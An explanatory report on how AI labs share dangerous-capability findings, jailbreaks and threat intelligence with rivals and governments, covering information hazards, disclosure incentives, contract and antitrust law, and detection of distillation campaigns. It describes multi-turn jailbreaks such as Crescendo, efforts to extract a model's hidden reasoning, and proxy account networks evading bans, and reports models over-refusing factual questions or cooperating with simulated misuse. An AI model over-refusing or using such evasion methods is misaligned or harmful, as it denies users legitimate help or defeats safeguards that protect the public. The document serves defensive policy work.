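# How AI labs share dangerous-capability information with rivals and other trusted parties but not the public, and the law this needs

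## What is shared, with whom, and why it is kept from the public

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test those models for dangerous skills. They check, for example, whether a model can give real help with biological or chemical weapons, or can find and exploit flaws in software. Some of what the testers learn would help other people protect themselves but would also help an attacker. One way to handle such knowledge is selective sharing, in which the lab gives it to named recipients under conditions and withholds it from the public.

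In 2023 leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House. One, reproduced in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on the views of more than 20 people from industry, government and research, who ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second in importance among the field's security tasks. Gekker and colleagues write that labs still learn most of this alone and share it inconsistently, if at all.

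### True information that can do harm

The case for withholding information rests on the idea of an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in general terms in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined it as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it.

Bostrom distinguished several ways information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Once people know that a nuclear bomb is possible, for example, a capable group can work out much of the rest. Pointing out the most potent options can create an attention hazard even when the facts are already published, because it shortens an attacker's search through countless options.

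Secrecy is also risky, because an adversary can learn from a clumsy attempt to suppress information that it is worth having. Bostrom also listed the danger that a competitor grows stronger by learning what a firm knows, which complicates every case in the field. A lab that keeps quiet about a dangerous capability may be protecting the public, its lead over its rivals, or both, and outsiders can't tell which. Bostrom did not try to weigh the harms he listed against the benefits of openness, and showing that information is hazardous does not settle who should have it.

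### Kinds of information and kinds of recipient

Labs might selectively share five main kinds of information, which stay useful for different lengths of time. A flaw in a safeguard, such as a jailbreak (wording that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse), loses much of its value to an attacker once the lab fixes it. Knowledge of a threat actor's behaviour, such as the accounts and methods of a group that abuses a model, stays useful until the group notices and changes its habits. A capability finding, the discovery that a model can do something dangerous, cannot be patched in the ordinary sense. The lab can put safeguards around the skill, but other labs' models may acquire it too. An honest account of an incident may expose the lab to blame or lawsuits. Access to the model itself goes further than any report, because the recipient can make its own discoveries and use the dangerous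 skill.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange some dangerous-capability information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sorts what they exchange into vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society.

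A lab can share what it knows with one rival or with a group of rivals, such as the Forum's members. It can also tell defenders, the people who would have to stop the harm, such as those who maintain the software under attack or the firms that make DNA to order. Or it can tell governments or the public.

Suppose a lab finds, shortly before release, that its new model gives real help with a dangerous biological task. Volunteers without specialist training get much further with the model than with a search engine. The lab could share the fact that the model can do this, the test method (whom it recruited, what it asked them to do and how it scored them), or the exact prompts that draw out the help.

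| Recipient | With the bare fact | With the test method | With the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival | Tests its own model for the same skill; also learns that a strong competitor is on the way | Runs the same test and compares results | Checks how its own model answers and trains it to refuse |
| A club of rivals | Does the same across most of the leading models | Agrees on a common test | Builds shared defences, with many more people holding copies |
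| Defenders (here, DNA firms) | Tighten their checks on orders | Judge how strong the evidence is | Almost nothing |
| Governments | Warn other developers and prepare a response | Have specialists check the result and test other models | Reproduce the finding and judge whether the answers would work |
| The public | Questions the lab and presses for rules; an attacker learns which model to try | Checks the lab's reasoning; an attacker may learn which steps matter | Gains little protection; an attacker can repeat the misuse |

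A lab that shares with a single rival can usefully give it the finding, the method and the prompts. The rival's engineers need the prompts most, because it is hard to build a defence from a vague description of an attack. The lab can hold the rival to a contract, and it knows who has the copies. In a group of six, every member should still get the finding and the method, but the prompts should go only to the teams that build safeguards, because each extra copy adds to the risk of a leak. The lab can also leave out the model's name and release date, which nobody needs in order to test a different model.

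A DNA firm runs no chatbot, so it has no use for the prompts. It needs to know which step of the dangerous task has become easier so that it can check orders for that step more closely. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports a similar preference among participants in a workshop on modeling how AI systems could lead to real-world harm. They wanted general insights shared widely, but detailed scenarios and parameters kept within trusted technical bodies. Some thought a risk model's structure was more useful to outsiders than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive and apply less well to other settings.

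Governments have the strongest claim to all of this information. An agency may employ people with classified knowledge who can tell whether the model's answers would work in practice, which a lab often cannot judge, and it can warn developers who belong to no information-sharing group. But labs worry about what else the agency might do with the material, and their published promises to share it are cautious. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy for a model that poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The company aims to give the authorities relevant information, which may include the model's characteristics, the design and results of its evaluations, and its plans for reducing the risk. The list covers the existence of the danger and how it was tested, but not the prompts. The paper gives the policy half marks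 because words like "may" and "aim to" commit the company to very little.

The public is the hard case, at least for the bare fact that a model has a dangerous capability. Publishing that fact creates an attention hazard, but withholding it leaves the people who would suffer from a mistake unable to question the lab's judgement that all is well. The right choice depends largely on how specific the statement is and whether the model is already on sale. An attacker would learn little from "Our model gives real help with some dangerous biological tasks", since labs openly say that they test for this, but would learn a good deal more if the lab named the task.

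The lab can publish part of its method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but cautions that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system, as opposed to testing for them, could be sensitive to share. Following that distinction, the lab could publish how it recruited and scored its volunteers but withhold how it elicited the capabilities from the model. It should keep the prompts private even after fixing its own model, because they may still work on someone else's.

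### Why labs share too little

Even when the right recipient is obvious, the lab that made the discovery has reasons not to share it. Its staff must write up the finding and its lawyers must clear it. Sharing it also means admitting that the lab's product is dangerous and may reveal something about an unreleased model, while most of the benefit goes to rivals.

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) models this problem for firms that share news of cyberattacks. In its simplest example, each of N firms gains G from every other firm that discloses, and loses L if it discloses itself. If z other firms disclose, a firm gets zG − L by disclosing and zG by staying silent. Staying silent is better by L whatever the others do, so no firm discloses. But if G is greater than L/(N − 1), all the firms would be better off if they all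 disclosed.

In an illustrative case with six labs, each lab gains 4 from every other lab's disclosure and loses 10 by making its own. If all six disclose, each gets 10 (five times 4, less 10). If none does, each gets nothing. But a lab that withholds its information while the other five disclose gets 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab's best move leaves all of them worse off than if they had all disclosed.

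But labs deal with each other repeatedly, which can change the answer. If the other five saw the silence at once and stopped sharing for good, the quiet lab would get 20 once instead of 10 in every round. It would be worse off if it values the next round at more than half of the present one. However, nobody can see at once that a lab has withheld a finding. Naghizadeh and Liu show that sufficiently patient firms can still cooperate under imperfect monitoring if either an outside body rates the quality of members' reports or the members have a channel for telling one another whom they suspect of holding back.

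All this assumes that disclosure hurts a firm more than it helps, which may not always be true for AI labs. Naghizadeh and Liu cite an earlier model, by Gal-Or and Ghose, in which customers reward firms for sharing and one firm's sharing encourages the other to share. A lab might also benefit from a rival's caution, since a disaster with one company's model could lead to new rules for all of them. The harm from disclosure surely also depends on the kind of information. Admitting to a jailbreak that works on everyone's models does a lab little harm, but a capability finding can reveal its product plans, so labs are probably more willing to share jailbreaks than news of what their next model can do.

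### The legal vocabulary

Sharing also carries legal risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that uncertainty about US antitrust law can deter labs even from cooperation that a court would probably uphold. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as per se illegal, chiefly those that fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, and condemn them without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefit.

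Competitively sensitive information is information that helps rivals stop competing, such as future prices, product strategies or data about particular customers. Felstead explains that firms that know these things about each other can coordinate without any formal agreement. In the biological case, the finding is a safety matter, but the model's planned launch date is competitively sensitive.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An owner who shares it with someone who has no duty to keep it confidential can lose legal protection for it.

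A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract in which the recipient promises to keep information confidential and usually accepts limits on how they may use it. If the recipient breaches the agreement, the owner can sue, but a court cannot make a leaked prompt secret again. An NDA between rivals also does not legalize an exchange that antitrust law forbids.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records that a US federal agency holds. It exempts some material, including trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but the agency decides whether an exemption applies, and a court may review that decision. A lab therefore has less control over test results it gives to an agency than over those it shares with a rival under a contract.

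### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum wants policymakers to distinguish three activities that people often call "information sharing". In information sharing in the strict sense, labs, researchers and governments continuously exchange what they know with one another in the hope of preventing harm, and the exchange depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority that a defined event has occurred, and a law or an order usually requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it while the event is still unfolding. The lab's own technical, legal and security staff do most of this work.

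In the invented case, the lab is sharing information when it tells other labs about its test result before anyone has misused the model. Suppose it then puts the model on sale, and a customer gets around the safeguards and obtains the dangerous help. The lab must report this event if it meets the legal threshold. Closing the customer's account and fixing the safeguard are part of the lab's response.

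The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will tell each other less if sharing information can trigger a duty to report it. It would require reports only for precisely defined events and leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels. It adds that a duty to report does not give the authority receiving the reports the capacity to act on them. The Forum's members include companies that would have to report, so narrow definitions suit them. Even so, the warning makes sense, because companies have less reason to share material if doing so can oblige them to report it. But under the Forum's arrangement, each lab would decide for itself whether to mention a near miss, and if it didn't, neither its rivals nor the government would have any way of knowing that the near miss had happened.

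## The Frontier Model Forum agreement and direct exchanges between labs

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about ways that people could attack or misuse their models. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had spent about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers working out what they could share and what legal protection they needed. The Forum had also helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people who abused its models. Such notices work for findings a lab is willing to publish, but the labs needed a contract to share the rest.

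### What the agreement covers

Members can share three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or corrupted material planted in the training data. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and members can share who is behind them, how they work and what technical traces they leave. Capabilities of concern include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, skill at cyberattacks, and the ability to act autonomously.

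A chatbot that invents a legal citation would presumably fall outside all three. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams who build defences and gets them information they can act on. It also gives the companies fewer occasions to discuss business, which matters because they are competitors.

The agreement also lets recipients use shared information only for listed purposes. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine, all tied to safety or security.

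### One jailbreak, from finder to recipient

Kumari's *AI jailbreak* describes Crescendo, a jailbreak technique that Microsoft identified, in which a user asks a series of harmless questions that steer the model towards something it would normally refuse. Microsoft said Crescendo could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Suppose an independent researcher finds a new series of such questions that gets Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking.

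The researcher has not signed the Forum's agreement and needs another way to report the finding. Anthropic accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that passes reports of security flaws to companies. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. He leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. Even he finds that they dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't promise to act. If the researcher had broken another member's model, the finding might never have reached anyone who could share it.

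Anthropic's staff then have to judge how bad the jailbreak is. In a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic proposes four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

Staff add up the scores to reach a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores would have been.

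The last score measures how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak. It is 0 if a trusted reporter keeps the jailbreak confidential, and the maximum if the jailbreak is already public. This is a reasonable measure of present danger, because fewer people can use a secret technique. But a researcher who keeps a jailbreak confidential may also lower its rating, and so reduce the pressure on the lab to fix the flaw. Anthropic can choose to raise the final level above the calculated one, for example when it has no quick fix, but cannot lower it below that.

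The Forum published the first version of its own framework for rating jailbreaks in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the system security teams use to score ordinary software flaws. A common scale should help members decide which of their rivals' reports to read first.

Anthropic now has to decide whether and when to tell the other five members. If it tells them at once, more people will know how to break Fable 5 before the flaw is fixed, but if it waits until it has a fix, the others stay exposed to a technique that may work on their models too. The Forum has not published a deadline for sharing, and since the agreement is voluntary, there may not be one.

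If Anthropic shared the questions with another member's safety team, the nine permitted uses would allow the team to do roughly the following.

| Permitted use | What the recipient could do with the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Work out which groups of attackers use this kind of questioning |
| Safe development of models | Generate variations on the questions and train its model to refuse them |
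| Incident response | Prepare for the day when its own customers start using the technique |
| Model evaluations | Add the technique to its safety tests for new models |
| Safeguards | Adjust the filters that check questions and answers |
| Safety research | Study why a chain of harmless questions defeats safety training |
| Safety guidance development | Revise its internal rules on when a model is safe to release |
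| Monitoring and detection systems | Look for accounts that ask questions in the same pattern |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its own systems for the flaw and repair them |

The recipient could not use the information for any other purpose. Its sales staff could not tell customers that Fable 5 is easy to break. Its engineers could not collect the hacking advice that the jailbreak gets from Fable 5 and use it to make their own model better at hacking. Its strategists could not study Fable 5's answers for hints about what Anthropic will build next.

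Other uses are harder to classify. Several members sell security products, and a detection rule based on the jailbreak would protect their customers and also make money. The Forum allows work on threat detection "solely for safety and security purposes", which leaves it unclear whether a member may sell the result. It is also unclear whether a recipient may try the jailbreak on Fable 5 to check that Anthropic has fixed it. The Forum limits vulnerability assessments to an organization's own systems, but its description of model evaluations has no such limit. A good contract would specify whether each of these uses is allowed, and this one may already do so.

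### What the Forum reports, and what outsiders can't check

In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had shared information under the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gives examples, from vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories" to improved safety protocols, and reports that the exchange helped firms make their models safer. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test questions for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve good or harmful ends. In May it added that the first year had brought "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

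These are the Forum's claims about its own work. It doesn't publish the number of jailbreaks that members shared, or describe any attack that failed because one lab had warned another. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could learn from a detailed account what to try on a model outside the group. But they would learn almost nothing from a yearly count of reports and the fixes that followed.

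The Forum reports that members shared "the covered information", which could include all three categories, but its examples are weaknesses and safety practices. It doesn't mention a case in which one lab told the others that its new model could do something dangerous. The exchange may be working best where labs have the least to lose by sharing.

The text of the agreement does not appear to be public, so outsiders don't know what happens to a member that leaks a jailbreak, uses it to improve a product, or takes everyone else's reports and contributes nothing. They also don't know whether anyone audits the recipients or can expel a member. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a US House committee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that the Forum's members are party to a "voluntary information sharing side agreement". His phrase suggests that the agreement accompanies another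 contract, possibly the membership terms, and any penalties could be in either.

This matters because members have an incentive to free-ride. In Naghizadeh and Liu's model, an outside body rates members' reports. The Forum is well placed to do this, but it has not said publicly whether it does.

Independent accounts of the exchange are scarce. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times in April 2026, describes members using it to detect unauthorized distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

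Another way to check is to test the models themselves. In July 2026, FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, whose developer is outside the exchange, could each be jailbroken for under $300. Google has been in the exchange from the start, so membership does not guarantee strong safeguards. Perhaps nobody had shared the attacks that worked, or Google knew about them and had not yet acted.

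### Who is outside

The most obvious non-member is Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. (CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* calls it SpaceXSI.) Smaller developers such as Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France are not members either, nor are Chinese labs such as DeepSeek. A jailbreak that works on a member's model may well work on non-members' models, and an attacker refused by one model can try another.

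The Forum knows this, and in February 2026 it announced plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, beginning with other leading AI companies. In May it was still working on the expansion. One reason to go slowly is that more recipients mean more chances of a leak. Another is that a small firm may not have a separate safety team to receive the details of a jailbreak. Developers who release their models for anyone to download have a further problem, because they can fix the next version but can't recall the copies people already have.

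One compromise would be to give outsiders the finished defence without the attack. For instance, a smaller lab could receive a filter that recognizes the dangerous pattern of questions, but not the questions themselves. The Forum says it wants to share tools that are too sensitive to publish, which might include such filters. The lab would have to trust the filter without seeing everything it was built to stop, but it would be better off than with no filter.

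Some companies outside the Forum have also made promises alongside its members. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration in which companies promise to give early warnings. Google and Meta had not signed, and BetaKit adds that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. A promise to warn also leaves open whom to warn and what the recipient may do with the warning, which a contract would need to specify.

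### The clauses such a contract needs

The scope clause should define what members may share and list what they may not, including prices, launch dates and customer names. Before a report goes out, someone, perhaps a lawyer or a member of the Forum's staff, has to check it against that list and remove prohibited details, such as an unreleased model's name in a capability finding.

Use limits are harder to write for AI than for most industries because a recipient can train a model on the shared material. The recipient can delete a file of prompts when the contract ends, but it can't easily remove what a model has learned from them. So the contract has to set rules for training in advance. For example, it could allow engineers to train a model to refuse the prompts but forbid them to train it on the harmful answers.

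To limit onward sharing, the labs can use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that cybersecurity teams use to show who may receive information. Red restricts information to its direct recipients. Amber lets them share it within their organization and with clients who need to know, and a stricter form of amber keeps it inside the organization. Green allows sharing within a wider community, such as other security teams, but not publicly. Clear puts no limit on sharing.

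The strict form of amber suits the questions used in most jailbreaks. Red would stop the engineer who received the questions from showing them to the colleague who had to build the filter. Ordinary amber would allow sharing with clients who need to know, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have very many business clients, many of whom could claim such a need. A general description of the technique could be labelled green, and the news that customers should install an update could be labelled clear. The labels are only a convention, so the contract has to make them binding.

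The intellectual property clause should leave ownership of the original finding with the lab that shared it and license the others to use it for the listed purposes. It also has to cover what recipients build from the finding. If one of them sees a jailbreak, then invents and patents a filter against it, the lab that reported the jailbreak could have to pay to protect its own model. Members could avoid this by agreeing to license such defences to one another. Technology contracts also commonly include a "residuals" clause, which lets staff freely use whatever they remember. Members should watch for one, because an engineer can remember a short jailbreak word for word.

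Internal separation means keeping the people who receive reports away from the people who set prices and plan products. Each lab could name its recipients and record who opens each report. Separation is easier at Microsoft than at a company with fifty employees, where the person who fixes safeguards may also decide what to launch next. A recipient's nationality can also matter, because US export-control law can treat giving certain technical information to a foreign colleague as an export. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under both export-control and antitrust law.

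The breach clause has to take effect quickly, because a lawsuit can't undo a leak and the damage would be hard to value in money. Suspending the party that leaked is quicker than suing, provided the other parties can identify it. Giving each recipient a slightly different version of a document would help them trace a leak. The contract should also say who bears the loss if a report is wrong, or if a recipient ignores a correct one. The law firm Holland & Knight lists liability allocation and trade secret protection among the legal risks, beyond antitrust, of proposals for labs to slow AI development together. Both risks also arise when labs share information.

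Lawsuits create another gap. CBS News reported that in November 2026 a coalition of non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's company, alleging that they knowingly built technology that poses catastrophic risks. Such plaintiffs would have an obvious reason to request a file of dangerous-capability findings, because it shows what each company knew and when. A private contract can't override a court order to hand over the file, but it can require the recipient to tell the lab that supplied the information, so that the lab can ask the court to keep the file sealed.

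Finally, a member that leaves or is bought by another company should lose access to new reports but keep its duty to protect the old ones. Otherwise a lab could join, collect a year's worth of jailbreaks and leave with no duty to protect them.

### How a careless disclosure can cost a lab its secret

Without confidentiality terms, a lab can also lose its trade-secret rights, as the Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Recipients who owe no duty of confidence are free to use the secret or repeat it. If Anthropic emailed a new testing method to five rivals without a confidentiality agreement, it might have no trade-secret claim against any of them, or against a sixth company that got the method from one of the five.

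A company can lose trade-secret protection for information it shares under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) if it doesn't follow the agreement's terms. Convolve, a small technology firm, discussed its disk-drive technology with Compaq and Seagate under an NDA that required it to confirm in writing, within 20 days, that what it had disclosed was confidential. It failed to do so for some of the disclosures, and in 2013 a federal appeals court held that it had lost trade-secret protection for them. Labs could make the same mistake, since an engineer who warns a rival by phone during an attack may forget to send the written confirmation. Their contract should treat everything shared through the exchange as confidential from the start.

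Trade-secret law suits some of the Forum's material better than the rest. A testing method, or a finding about an unreleased model, has obvious commercial value while competitors don't know it. A jailbreak's value is less clear, and the law doesn't stop anyone from discovering the same technique independently. The researcher who found the jailbreak in Fable 5 also still knows it, so Anthropic can't assure the other labs that it will stay secret unless that researcher has promised to keep quiet. To keep jailbreaks secret, the labs depend mostly on their contracts and on the goodwill of the people who find them.

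### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Labs can also give each other access to their models and publish what they find. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They published their results that August in separate reports, both titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

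Each company gave the other access through its API, the connection that software developers use to send questions to a model, so the testers could question the models without receiving copies of them. Both companies also relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model, such as filters that would have interrupted the tests. This let the testers see how the model itself behaved when nothing blocked a bad answer.

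Some of the published results were unflattering. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. Readers could compare the two companies' accounts, which nobody outside the Forum can do with its members' reports.

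Publication was fairly safe because the companies mainly studied how models tend to behave, and all the models were already on sale. Learning that a model flatters its users or refuses too many questions doesn't help anyone build a weapon. It would be riskier to publish a new technique for drawing out weapons advice, or a finding about a model that no customer had yet used.

Mutual testing has its own weaknesses. Each lab used tests it had developed while working on its own models, which may have made those models look better. Mutual testing also depends on continued access to the rival's models. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of service, although it said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. A lab that loses access to a rival's API can't go on testing, though it can still study any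 jailbreaks it has already received through the Forum.

### The talks of September 2026

A year later OpenAI and Anthropic were talking again, this time with Google DeepMind. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the talks and, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), said they had been under way for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that the talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow development, and that Lehane saw no need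 for an antitrust waiver.

The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called in July for a US organization to test the most powerful models before release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the American securities industry polices its own brokers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The labs had first wanted federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). By late September they were planning to go ahead without it, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

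李 describes the plan in detail in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article that draws on The Information's reporting. The new Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, accredit auditors, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and spell out what the labs' existing voluntary promises require of them. The Forum passes warnings between companies that have chosen to share them, while the new body would set standards against which auditors could judge a company.

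The plan fits poorly with what Meserole had told Congress in June. He argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions, but three of the Forum's six members were soon planning one. 李 also reports that someone who had worked with the Forum was doubtful, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organizations to answer public worry without solving the underlying problem.

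Competitors worry about who will write the rules. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The planners don't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, although a sufficiently capable model could bring them in later. The competitors' objection has some force, because three companies could easily write a standard that fits how they already work and costs everyone else more to meet.

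The planners had also not decided whether the new body would test models itself. Some doubted that CAISI, the US government centre that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, had the resources to do enough testing. If the new body did its own testing, it would soon hold dangerous-capability findings about all three founders' models, and each founder would want to know how much of that information the other two could see.

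## Pooling evidence against model copying

Labs also hold evidence about companies that copy their models through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". Much distillation is unobjectionable. Google, for example, distills its large Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Flash versions (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Academics also distill models, and labs mostly tolerate this as long as nobody builds a competing product. Distillation becomes adversarial when the copier breaks the provider's terms, typically by asking the model a huge number of questions and training a rival on the answers. The copier can then speed up or skip part of the work of training its own model, though it doesn't get the teacher model.

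### How a campaign hides

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how Chinese labs get it anyway, through proxy services that resell access using large networks of fraudulent accounts. These networks send some requests to Anthropic directly and others through cloud companies that offer Claude. When Anthropic bans one account, another takes its place. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used to copy Claude with those of unrelated customers.

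A single request usually looks harmless. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, a request a real analyst might well make. Anthropic could recognize the campaign only because variations on such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. But Anthropic can't see the accounts that the same network has opened with OpenAI or Google, and a cloud company may hold the billing records for customers who reach Claude through its service.

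In a hypothetical example, three labs each investigate any network origin (an internet address, or a block of them) once they count 50 accounts from it. A copier runs 120 accounts from one origin, 40 at each lab, so no lab investigates. If the labs pool their counts, they find all 120 accounts and all three investigate. Any two labs could also have caught the copier by pooling their counts, since 80 is above the threshold.

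Each lab could instead lower its own threshold to 40, but then it would have to investigate every office with 40 users, and the copier could cut back to 39 accounts per lab. Pooling also produces false alarms. A university with 20 accounts at each lab has 60 in the pooled records, so the labs would need a second sign of copying, such as nearly identical prompts, before banning anyone.

In this example, exchanging only suspicious cases would achieve nothing, because no lab had found the origin suspicious. The labs would have to pool records of accounts that nobody yet suspects, most of which belong to ordinary customers.

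A lab can catch a large campaign by itself. Anthropic traced three to particular companies with high confidence, and it drew on other firms that had seen the same activity only in some cases. Pooling should help most with campaigns that are small at each lab, but nobody knows how many of those the labs have missed, so it is hard to say how much pooling would help in practice.

### What the labs could pool

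The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has listed four kinds of information that labs could usefully share, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Sharing any of them could also expose people who have done nothing wrong.

| Indicator | What it could reveal about a copier | Privacy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Account data, such as payment details | One payer behind accounts at several labs | Identifies customers and tells each lab who buys from its rivals |
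| Network origins | Many accounts behind one proxy service | Innocent customers may use the same addresses |
| Behaviour patterns, such as timing and volume | Accounts that take turns, or all switch to a new model together | May expose what a person or company is working on |
| Hashed prompts | The same question sent to several labs | Lets a lab test guesses about what someone asked |

A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text. The same text always produces the same code, and the code is very difficult to turn back into the text, so two labs can compare codes to discover that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. But changing one word changes the code, and copiers vary their prompts. Looser methods of matching would catch these variations but reveal more about the text. Hashing also gives little protection to short or predictable prompts, because anyone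 who can guess the prompt can hash the guess and look for a match.

Technical records can identify people even without the text of their prompts. Anthropic used request metadata to trace some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and matched others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The same methods could identify a journalist who used a proxy service to reach Claude from China.

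A mistake would also do more damage if several labs acted on it. Toner warns that many measures against distillation are likely to flag legitimate users. If one lab wrongly bans a researcher, they can go to another, but a researcher on a shared list could lose access to every leading model. The labs could reduce the risk by having a trusted third party compare their records and report only the matches that cross the threshold. In the invented example, that party would name one network origin and keep the rest of the data to itself. Customers would still need a way to appeal.

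### What the labs disclosed in February 2026

On 12 February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The attackers tried to make it reveal the full version, apparently to copy its ability to reason in languages other than English. Google recognized the attack while it was happening and protected the full reasoning. Google attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world.

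On the same day, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work, according to *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026). In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI described accounts associated with DeepSeek employees who developed ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had also written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically. The quoted passages don't give the number of accounts or prompts.

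Anthropic followed on 23 February with the most detailed account. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese labs.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
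| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

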